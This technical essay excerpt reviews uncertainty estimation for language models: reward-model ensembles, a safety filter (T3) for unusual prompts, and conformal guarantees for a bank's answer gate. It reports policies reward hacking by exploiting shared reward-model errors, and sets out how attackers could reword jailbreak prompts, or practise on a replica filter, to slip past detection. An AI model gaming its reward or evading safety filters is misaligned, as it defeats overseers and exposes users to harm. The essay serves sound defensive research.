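Judges of medium quality lowered the AUROC of the best uncertainty score by 0.09 on average and raised that of the worst by 0.04. Some of this narrowing is expected, because with about 100 human labels per model and dataset, chance probably helped the score that came first and hurt the one that came last. But even judges that agreed with humans to a similar degree produced noticeably different rankings of the uncertainty scores. Evaluating a judge therefore requires checking both its accuracy and whether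 it ranks the uncertainty scores as human labels do.

The results in this section depend on judges to different degrees. Detecting that an article came from CNN needs no judge, because the source is known. Multiple-choice answers and the numbers in GSM8K are easy to check, so the gains there for the distance regression and the boundary distance depend little on a judge. The results on long medical answers and summaries are less certain, because Vazhentsev and colleagues used automated quality scores both to train the regression and to test it. The regression may therefore have learned to predict some of the judge's mistakes along with the model's.

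## Reward models and safety filters

Developers train a language model to raise the scores that a reward model gives its answers. A safety filter blocks some prompts, and some users reword theirs until one gets through. In both cases the inputs are no longer a random sample, because training or users search for inputs that the detector gets wrong.

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. The rewards r determine the probability of each choice:

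P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If two replies to a bank customer have rewards of 3 and 1, the first is preferred with a probability of 0.88. Developers use the rewards in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights of the answering model, called the policy, to increase its average reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy. Past some point, further optimization often raises the reward while the real quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking.

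### What selection does to errors

Suppose the quality of the bank's replies varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The error averages zero for a random reply. The highest-scoring of 16 replies has an average reward of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25. The other 1.25 is error, because choosing the highest reward favors overrated replies as well as good ones.

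Selection can defeat an uncertainty score in the same way. Suppose one reply in a hundred is bad but gets a higher reward than any good reply, and a gate catches 95 percent of these bad replies. Among random replies, only 5 in 10,000 are bad and pass the gate. If the bank keeps the highest-scoring reply that passes, the chance of a bad one is

1 − 0.9995ⁿ

The chance that at least one of n sampled replies is bad and passes the gate is 0.8 percent for n = 16, 39 percent for n = 1,000 and 99.8 percent for n = 12,500. The gate still catches 95 percent of bad replies, as it did in testing, but a larger sample is more likely to include one that it misses. Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling, since it can make the policy produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

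### Reward models from one checkpoint

Ensembles are an obvious candidate for detecting answers that a reward model overrates. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles from pretrained models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each member the same pretrained weights and a new random output layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They also randomly weighted each comparison by 0 or 2, separately for each member, so that the members learned from different data.

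They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. With 4,096 labels in total, choosing the comparisons on which the members disagreed most did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing at random. The selection rule or the data could have been at fault, so they also tested the disagreement directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so that they knew the exact error of each prediction.

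The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, and Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough. The averaged predictions were well calibrated even though the ensemble did not estimate epistemic uncertainty well.

They attribute this to the shared checkpoint, which keeps the ensemble members similar, and suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. They tested only summarization and did not include separately pretrained members, so their explanation remained a conjecture.

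### Penalizing disagreement

A weak correlation on ordinary summaries does not rule out a benefit during optimization, when answers become less ordinary. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested for such a benefit in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a method that Gao and colleagues had recently introduced. A large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stands in for human judgement and labels the training comparisons. Smaller reward models learn from these labels, and the gold model then measures the quality of the optimized answers.

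Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same checkpoint with different random seeds and combined their rewards in three ways: the mean, the lowest reward, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table shows each method's result for three invented replies, with λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Rewards from the five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
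| Sound answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off-topic reply that one member overrates | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Wordy non-answer that all members overrate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean ranks the off-topic reply above the sound answer, while the two cautious rules don't. All three put the wordy non-answer first.

With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores led to over-optimization. Taking the mean score did lead to it when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, a rate close to how often human raters disagree. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

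In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced over-optimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Eliminating it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

They also tracked the variance among the members. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean reward, but only about 20 percent when the objective penalized variance. Without the penalty, the policy therefore moved towards answers on which the members disagreed, which may be why the ensemble helped more here than one would expect from Gleave and Irving's correlation. The small increase under the penalty could mean that the answers stayed reliable, or that the policy found errors on which the members agree.

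Because the gold model defines what counts as a good answer, the experiment cannot reveal a flaw in human labels, such as a general preference for long answers.

### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's conjecture about the checkpoint, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds, or with only different fine-tuning seeds.

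Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make rewards comparable across ensemble members. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's rewards for a prompt doesn't change its preferences. If one member gives two replies rewards of 3 and 1 and another gives them 1 and −1, both assign a probability of 0.88 to the first reply being preferred. But the variance of each reply's reward is 1, which looks like disagreement. The team added a small training penalty on the squared sum of each pair's rewards, which pushes both members towards 1 and −1. Gleave and Irving had avoided the problem by measuring the variance of the preference probabilities.

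The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed as the one that chose an answer also overrated it, while models with another seed rated it much lower. This difference persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning further reduced the agreement between models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

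Ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds led to better answers than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, although pretraining several models takes a lot of compute.

Even these ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the members rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize. They had learned from the same preference data, and changing the random seed does not remove a pattern in that data.

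### Later work on reward uncertainty

Several later projects tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three linear heads, and the two reached similar gold rewards. This may be because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are little more diverse than heads on the same encoder. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members also differ inside the encoder, were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads.

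Other reward models estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The first returns a distribution of rewards, whose variance represents ambiguity in human preferences. The second is Bayesian and has a distribution over its weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The first kind could help where raters disagree, but its variance is learned from the same data as the reward, and nothing in training makes that variance large for the unusual answers that optimization produces.

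*RewardUQ* compared uncertainty methods for reward models and found that the best one depended on the case. It left out policy training so that the effects of reinforcement learning would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The comparison therefore does not show which method would remain reliable when a policy is optimized against the reward model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out examples and sets intervals wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. About the same share of new examples from the same source should then fall within their intervals. The method gives unreliable rewards less weight during training. On three preference datasets, its uncertainty estimates ranked reward predictions better than the alternatives did. Most of the experiments did not train a policy,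 though, and the paper warns that a severe shift during policy optimization may make the intervals less reliable. One reason to expect this is that optimization selects answers for high reward rather than drawing them at random like the held-out examples.

A density score on the reward model's embeddings could detect such a shift even when the models agree. But it would also penalize answers that are unfamiliar because they are better than anything in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar point about the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away even where that would be an improvement.

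### A filter for unusual prompts

Most safety filters are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, so they can miss new kinds of attack. *Trust The Typical* instead models acceptable prompts and flags whatever departs from them. Its system, T3, works as follows:

1. Embed every text with three public encoders and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Draw a ball around each safe reference text, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. For a new prompt, record whether it falls inside any ball ("precision") and how many balls it falls inside ("density").
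3. Draw a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested. Record what share of the reference texts falls inside it ("recall") and whether any do ("coverage").
4. Fit a density model to the resulting twelve numbers for safe texts, and flag prompts whose numbers are unusual.

T3's density model is either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples. The main experiments used a reference set of about 40,000 prompts and answers from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. The main text lists three collections, and the appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, which the paper elsewhere describes as full of toxic content.

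The table gives results for the support vector version. The competitors are trained safety classifiers, commercial moderation services and other out-of-distribution detectors.

| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: reported FPR95 | Lowest FPR95 of a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
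| OR-Bench (toxic prompts, against safe ones that look risky) | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% |
| WildGuardMix (prompts labelled by people) | 0.888 | 36.6% | 59.9% |
| BeaverTails (adversarial prompts) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (adversarial prompts) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95 percent of harmful ones, but its numbers fit the reverse definition. The OR-Bench test had 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts. Its reported FPR95, 25.17 percent, equals 151 of the 600 toxic prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage. The FPR95 column therefore probably shows the share of harmful prompts that pass when the filter accepts 95 percent of safe ones. If so, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent in every row, and a service whose users are nearly all harmless would block about one prompt in twenty,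 regardless of the kind of attack it faces.

The results also depend on which prompts are tested together, because of step 3. Suppose a harmful prompt lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest safe reference text. In a batch of similar attacks, its k-th neighbour might be 0.3 away, so its ball contains no safe text and its coverage is 0. If it arrives alone among ordinary messages, its k-th neighbour might be 1.2 away, so its coverage is 1. T3 relies heavily on recall and coverage, the features that depend on the batch. The reported FPR95 on four benchmarks was below 4 percent using only those two features, compared with between 21 and 35 percent using only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch.

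Results also depend on the encoder, and a larger one can do worse. T3's reported FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0 to 39.8 percent when it used an encoder with 8 billion parameters.

### Unusual and unsafe

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions and the harmful texts came from other sources. A detector can do well on OffensEval by recognizing social media posts, whether or not they are offensive. Testing it on harmless posts from the same source would show how much of the 0.994 comes from style. OR-Bench is a better test in this respect, since its safe and toxic prompts come from one benchmark and T3 used 3,500 of the safe ones as references. T3 still had an AUROC of 0.934 there, but Llama Guard, a trained classifier, had a lower FPR95.

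Harmful requests can also be more typical of the safe data than safe requests are. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, so the harmful requests mostly lay closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe test prompts did. A bank would have the same difficulty with a customer who asks how to move money out of a relative's account without the relative noticing, because that message resembles ordinary questions about transfers more than a harmless request for a soup recipe does.

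*Trust The Typical* reports that every method did no better than chance on hh-rlhf, a dataset of answer pairs labelled with human preferences. The AUROC was about 0.5 when the preferred answers were treated as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two answers in a pair often differ by only a phrase or a word, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Rejected answers are not always harmful, so this is a harsh test of a safety filter. But a reward model has to distinguish between such answers, and distance from typical text did not help.

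The paper concludes that the method works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions of embedding space, and proposes passing borderline prompts to a model that can reason about intent. That model would receive only the prompts T3 classifies as borderline, so it would miss harmful requests that look entirely typical.

### Prompts chosen to pass the filter

One test of T3 used HILL, an attack published in 2025 that disguises harmful requests as a learner's questions, for instance by opening with "I am studying chemistry". T3 separated 46 such prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. The reported FPR95 of 4.35 percent corresponds to 2 of the 46, so two attacks probably got past the detector. The prompts are phrased in a similar, recognizable way, which may have made them easier to detect.

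HILL targets chat models that refuse harmful requests, and its prompts were not adjusted in response to T3's scores. An attacker who could see whether a prompt had passed the filter would keep rewording it. If each rewording had an independent 2 in 46 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 would pass is 89 percent. Real rewordings resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. A service could watch for accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly, but T3's encoders and reference collections are public, so an attacker could build a similar filter and practise on that first.

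## Testing a gate before relying on it

A gate needs a threshold, which a published AUROC doesn't provide. A bank could base the threshold on how many messages its staff can read. If they can read one in ten, the threshold is the uncertainty score that 10 percent of recent messages exceed. Khallaf and Sharoff report that withholding 10 percent of the texts in the sentence-difficulty task raised the average F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. The bank could instead start from the share of ordinary messages it is willing to withhold, or from the highest error rate it will accept among released answers. Statistical guarantees exist for both, but they cover different things.

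### Limiting false alarms with conformal p-values

The earlier cutoff of 9.21 for the squared Mahalanobis distance assumed that embeddings follow a bell curve. Conformal p-values need no such assumption. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use them to test whether a new item comes from the same distribution as a reference set. The bank trains its model and fits the class centres as before. It then takes n familiar messages that it used for neither purpose, the calibration set, and computes the distance u_i of each one. A new message with distance u gets the p-value

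p = (1 + number of calibration messages with u_i ≥ u) / (n + 1)

(The paper's scores are low for outliers, so its inequality points the other way.)

If 4 of 99 calibration messages lie at least as far out as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The soup recipe would probably lie further out than all 99, so its p would be 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 calibration messages. A gate that withholds messages with p ≤ 0.001 would therefore release everything unless it had at least 999 calibration messages.

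If a new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages, its distance is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. The chance that it is among the k largest is therefore k/(n + 1), so a gate that withholds messages with p ≤ 0.05 withholds at most 5 percent of familiar ones on average. This holds for any score. If the scores were random numbers, the gate would still withhold 5 percent of familiar messages, but it would also withhold only 5 percent of the recipes. The p-value therefore limits how often the gate withholds familiar messages but does not improve detection.

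The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have collected. The true rate at threshold t varies from set to set, following a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. With n = 99 messages and t = 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and the true rate has a 9 percent chance of exceeding 8 percent. With 1,999 messages, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

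Bates and colleagues also show how to adjust p-values upward so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration messages and a share of 90 percent, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to about 0.005. The gate then detects fewer unfamiliar texts at the same threshold, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for a bank that will use one calibration set for months.

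### When unfamiliar texts are rare

Suppose that 1 percent of the bank's messages are unfamiliar, and that the gate detects 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Of 10,000 messages, it would withhold these:

| Messages | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or 16 percent. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar messages, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

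share of correct flags = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts, 95 percent of the same gate's flags would be correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

A false flag can still catch an error, because the classifier may have mislabelled the message. The classifier mislabels 15.9 percent of ordinary messages, and these errors are almost unrelated to distance. It would therefore have mislabelled about 79 of the 495 familiar messages and labelled the other 416 correctly.

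If the detection rate stayed at 95 percent, reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would make 49 percent of the flags correct. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more unfamiliar texts, so the bank has to measure both rates at the threshold it will use.

If messages can wait until the end of the day, the bank can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the average share of false flags to a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the messages with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the average share of false flags is at most q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

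This procedure needs a large calibration set when unfamiliar texts are rare. With 1,000 messages a day and q = 0.1, the bank can flag ten messages only if all ten have p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 calibration messages. With only 99 calibration messages, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the bank would flag either no messages or at least 100.

A bank might also want to know whether the day's messages have changed as a whole. Fisher's method, a standard test, adds up the logarithms of the p-values but assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values are slightly correlated because they share a calibration set, and the effect becomes large over many messages. Bates and colleagues calculate that when there are three times as many new messages as calibration messages, and large numbers of both, a test meant to have a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 percent.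 They provide a corrected version of the test.

### An upper bound on errors among released answers

Conformal p-values limit how many familiar messages the gate withholds. A bank usually cares more about the share of released answers that are wrong, which it can bound by checking a random sample of those answers.

If the true error rate among released answers is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 299, this is 0.0495 when r is 1 percent, and lower for any higher r. So if the bank checks 299 randomly chosen released answers and finds no errors, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The same claim requires checking 473 answers if one is wrong, and 628 if two are.

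The example gate with a softmax threshold of 0.2 could not pass this test, because the classifier gets 6.8 percent of the released messages wrong. In a sample of 299, the bank would find about 20 errors, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of just under 10 percent.

The bank must choose the threshold and the sample size before it looks at the labels. If it tries ten thresholds on the same labels and keeps the best, some will by chance look better than they are. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 percent by ten, and each threshold then needs 528 released answers without an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, described at the start, includes a correction of this kind for its search over thresholds.

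A bound on the overall error rate also gives almost no information about errors on rare inputs. In the table above, 5 of the 9,410 released messages are unfamiliar. A random sample of 299 has about a 15 percent chance of including any of them, so the gate could pass the test even if all five answers were wrong. To collect 299 released answers to unfamiliar messages, the bank would have to search more than half a million released messages. It therefore has to test unfamiliar messages separately, with examples chosen for the purpose.

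### When the calibration data no longer match

Both guarantees require the calibration data and the new inputs to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information about what they contain. Random draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but calibration data collected last spring may not be exchangeable with today's inputs, because the source may have changed since then.

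A harmless change can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the bank's gate uses only the size of z₂, with a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary messages. The bank then introduces a chat app, and the new writing style moves every message by one standard deviation along z₂. The gate now flags 17 percent of ordinary messages, although the classifier labels them as accurately as before.

*ConfHit* (2026) repeats the exchangeability condition and points to extensions for when the mix of inputs has changed. These extensions give more weight to calibration examples of kinds that have become more common. They could help with the chat app if the old data include some messages in the new style, but they can't help with a recipe if the calibration set contains nothing like it.

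The guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings used to run a model. They tested the form of conformal prediction that returns a set of labels instead of an interval. The set includes every label whose score passes a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration examples so that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, here 90 percent.

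The audit covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets of multiple-choice or classification questions. Each model ran in twelve configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the model in use at 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated the threshold under each of the twelve configurations. The table shows how often the set contained the right label, averaged over the models.

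| Dataset | Same configuration | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth dataset, which contains phone commands, the average stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia, the average over the other configurations ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another, so a mismatch can also make the sets larger than necessary.

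Temperature can cause such failures because it changes the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose the correct label has log-odds of −1. Its probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. If labels need a probability of at least 0.2 to be included in the set, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes the correct label.

Changing the temperature also changes a gate's error rate. At a temperature of 1, the bank's softmax threshold of 0.2 releases 67 percent of ordinary messages with 6.8 percent errors. With the same model and messages, lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so the same threshold releases 83 percent and the error rate rises to 10.7 percent.

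The audit is weaker evidence about numerical precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser report that temperature and precision can each reduce coverage when the other is held fixed. But they held the other setting fixed only on the deployment side. The mismatched calibrations still included other temperatures, which may account for much of the loss in both tests.

A bank can avoid the temperature problem by always computing its score from the unscaled logits. Distance scores don't depend on the temperature, because it is applied after the embedding is computed. Lower precision does change the embedding, but the audit did not test distance scores. If the configuration may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each one and using the most cautious threshold. This restored the 90 percent target in nearly every case, but it made the sets larger. For a gate, the equivalent would be releasing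 fewer answers.

### Combining a score for ambiguity with one for unfamiliarity

The gate in the earlier example, with one threshold for distance and another for softmax uncertainty, is easy to calibrate. If the bank withholds every message with a softmax uncertainty above 0.2 or a distance p-value of 0.01 or less, the distance rule adds at most about one percentage point to the share of familiar messages withheld. Staff can also use the reason a message was withheld to decide what to do with it. For example, they might ask the sender of Q what they meant but forward U to another department.

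Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, instead merge the two into a single number. Distances and probabilities have different scales, so the method replaces each with its rank in a reference set. With u_D for the distance, u_S for softmax response and R for the rank, the score depends on two cutoffs:

- If u_D is low and u_S is not extreme, the score is the rank of u_S among the familiar texts only. This keeps it small.
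- If u_D is low and u_S is extreme, the score is the rank of u_S among all texts.
- If u_D is not low, the score is (1 − α) · R(u_D) + α · R(u_S).

The last rule keeps some weight on softmax response because classifiers often label unfamiliar texts correctly. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α and both cutoffs by minimizing the area under the risk-coverage curve on a fifth of the training data.

They tested the method on five toxicity datasets and three other tasks on which people often disagree. The table gives some of the areas for ELECTRA, with standard deviations over five seeds. Lower areas are better, and they are comparable only within a row. The last column shows how well a simple classifier could distinguish the embeddings of the test texts from those of the training texts.

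| Dataset | Softmax response | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid | F1 for telling test from training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 ± 5.0 | 11.8 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 2.3 | 0.02 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 71.0 ± 6.1 | 66.2 ± 7.0 | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 0.00 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 ± 33 | 436 ± 32 | 383 ± 34 | 0.08 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 ± 20 | 386 ± 53 | 386 ± 31 | 0.66 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 | 0.75 |

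The hybrid's main advantage is that it rarely does much worse than the better of its two parts. Its results track those of the distance score on ParaDetox and those of softmax response on the Amazon reviews. Its lead over the better part is often smaller than the variation between seeds, though 20 Newsgroups is the clearest exception. Deep ensembles were usually the strongest competitor, and only they clearly beat softmax response on ImplicitHate and the Amazon reviews. They added 400 percent to the computation, while the hybrid added less than 5 percent.

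The hybrid brought little benefit where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that errors then come mainly from unfamiliar texts, which the distance already handles well. That explanation doesn't fit the Amazon reviews, where the distance did far worse than softmax response. The settings may also have suited the test texts poorly because α and the cutoffs were tuned on data from the training source.

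Averaging ranks also discards information about extreme inputs. The recipe would rank above nearly all of the bank's ordinary messages on distance, but above only 52 percent of them on softmax response. With α = 0.5, its average percentile would be 76, lower than that of an ordinary message at the 80th percentile on both scores. The gate with two separate thresholds would still withhold the recipe.

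Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, compute several scores for each calibration input and keep them as a vector until the last step. They map the resulting cloud of points onto a simple reference cloud using a slightly smoothed version of optimal transport, which minimizes the total squared distance the points move. A new input's scores are mapped the same way, and its uncertainty is the distance of the mapped point from the origin. The calibration needs no labels or unfamiliar examples.

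If an input such as a recipe has a score vector far outside the calibration points, that vector would normally map to somewhere near the middle of the reference points, and the input would look ordinary. To prevent this, the method adds artificial points at five times the highest observed value of each score.

On images, this combination had an average AUROC of 0.874 for unfamiliar inputs and 0.880 for wrong labels. The best of its components scored 0.872 and 0.882, while Mahalanobis distance alone scored 0.661 and 0.639. Combining the scores therefore limited the harm from a bad component but did not do much better than a good one. In text experiments with three language models, covering factual questions, translation and exam questions, the combination had an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.594, compared with 0.584 for the best single score. None of the scores listed for text was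 a distance in embedding space, so these results do not show whether adding one helps.

In open-set classification, a system can answer "unknown", and that answer can be wrong. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, distinguish three errors: accepting an unknown text, rejecting a known one, and assigning a known text to the wrong class. Their method, adapted from face recognition, combines uncertainty about the class boundaries with uncertainty about the embedding. The embedding uncertainty is high for vague or noisy texts.

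A bank could use this idea to reduce the work that false flags create. The recipe is very far from every known class, so the system could automatically reply that it cannot help. Staff would see only messages near the boundary between known and unknown, or between two known classes.

The method's reported prediction rejection ratio on questions from Yahoo Answers was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for a baseline that measures only the quality of the text. On CLINC150, the ratios were 0.73 and 0.52. Many errors occur near class boundaries, which the baseline ignores, so these gains do not show how the method compares with a good softmax or distance score.

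### A protocol for comparing the methods

Most published comparisons leave out something a bank would need to know. The test below fills the main gaps, using the bank as an example.

1. **Write down the purpose.** The bank states the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, how many messages staff can read and what share of messages it expects to be unfamiliar. As Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend, it also states whether the model's configuration will stay fixed.

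2. **Give every method the same start.** All methods use the same encoder, training messages and number of labelled examples for tuning. Compute should also be equal. If the budget is five passes per message, five dropout passes compete with an ensemble of five and with one pass through an encoder that takes five times the compute. Training costs need a separate line.

3. **Separate the data by task.** One split is for training and another for choosing settings such as the dropout rate, the layer or α. A third is for fitting the recalibration map and choosing the threshold. The bank uses the test split only once. Messages from the same customer stay in the same split, since near-copies would make the test too easy.

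4. **Hold out whole classes.** The bank removes every message about mortgages, for instance, from all splits except the test, and later repeats the experiment with other topics. The pretrained encoder will have read about mortgages, so this tests unfamiliarity with the task data and not with the subject.

5. **Grade the shifts.** The test should run from near to far, for example from a new type of account to insurance claims, social media posts and recipes. It should include harmless shifts, such as complaints in dialect, for which the labels still apply. The familiar and unfamiliar texts should have similar lengths.

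6. **Freeze the thresholds.** The bank sets each method's threshold on the third split and doesn't move it for any of the shifted sets. If a researcher chooses a new threshold for each set, the test assumes knowledge that the bank won't have.

7. **Report what happens to released answers.** For each test set, this means coverage, the error rate with its upper bound, calibration among the released answers, and the share of correct answers withheld. Calibration over all answers is not enough, since the released ones are a selected group.

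8. **Break the results down by subgroup.** If 90 percent of released answers are in English with 1 percent errors and 10 percent are in another language with 10 percent errors, the overall rate is only 1.9 percent. To claim a rate below 1 percent for ten subgroups at once, with 95 percent confidence in all ten claims, the bank needs 528 released answers without an error in each.

9. **Run the gate without acting on it.** For a few weeks, staff handle messages as usual while the system records what the gate would have done. They label random samples of both the released and the withheld messages. A classifier that tries to tell current embeddings from calibration embeddings, like the one in the hybrid study, can warn of a shift. AUROC suits this check better than F1, which also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. Any change of model, precision or temperature means calibrating again.

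Since an ensemble also changes the answers, the bank should make two comparisons. First, it should rank the same fixed set of answers by each score, to compare the scores alone. Then it should let each complete system give its own answers, to compare what customers would receive.

A small difference in errors between two gates may be due to chance. If a gate releases 670 of 1,000 test messages and 6.8 percent of those released are errors, that is about 46 errors, with a standard error of 6.5, so a second gate with 40 errors may not be better. Testing both gates on the same messages and repeating the training with several seeds makes the comparison more precise.

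Before the test, the bank should also settle which results would count in favour of each method:

| Method | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Softmax response | No other method lowers the error rate at the same coverage by more than the margin the bank set beforehand, including on the held-out classes. |
| MC dropout | It ranks errors better than softmax response on the same answers, and one pass through a larger encoder with equal compute does not match it. |
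| Deep ensemble | Disagreement finds errors on held-out classes that the entropy of the averaged prediction misses, or the whole system makes fewer errors than one larger model with equal compute. |
| Density score | It withholds more wrong answers on near shifts and held-out classes than softmax response does at the same coverage, without withholding many correct answers on harmless shifts. |
| Combined gate | With frozen thresholds, it releases fewer errors than either of its parts at equal coverage, on kinds of shift that nobody used to tune it. |

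If different methods perform best on different test sets, the bank should weight each set's results by how often it expects such messages and how much harm a wrong answer would do.
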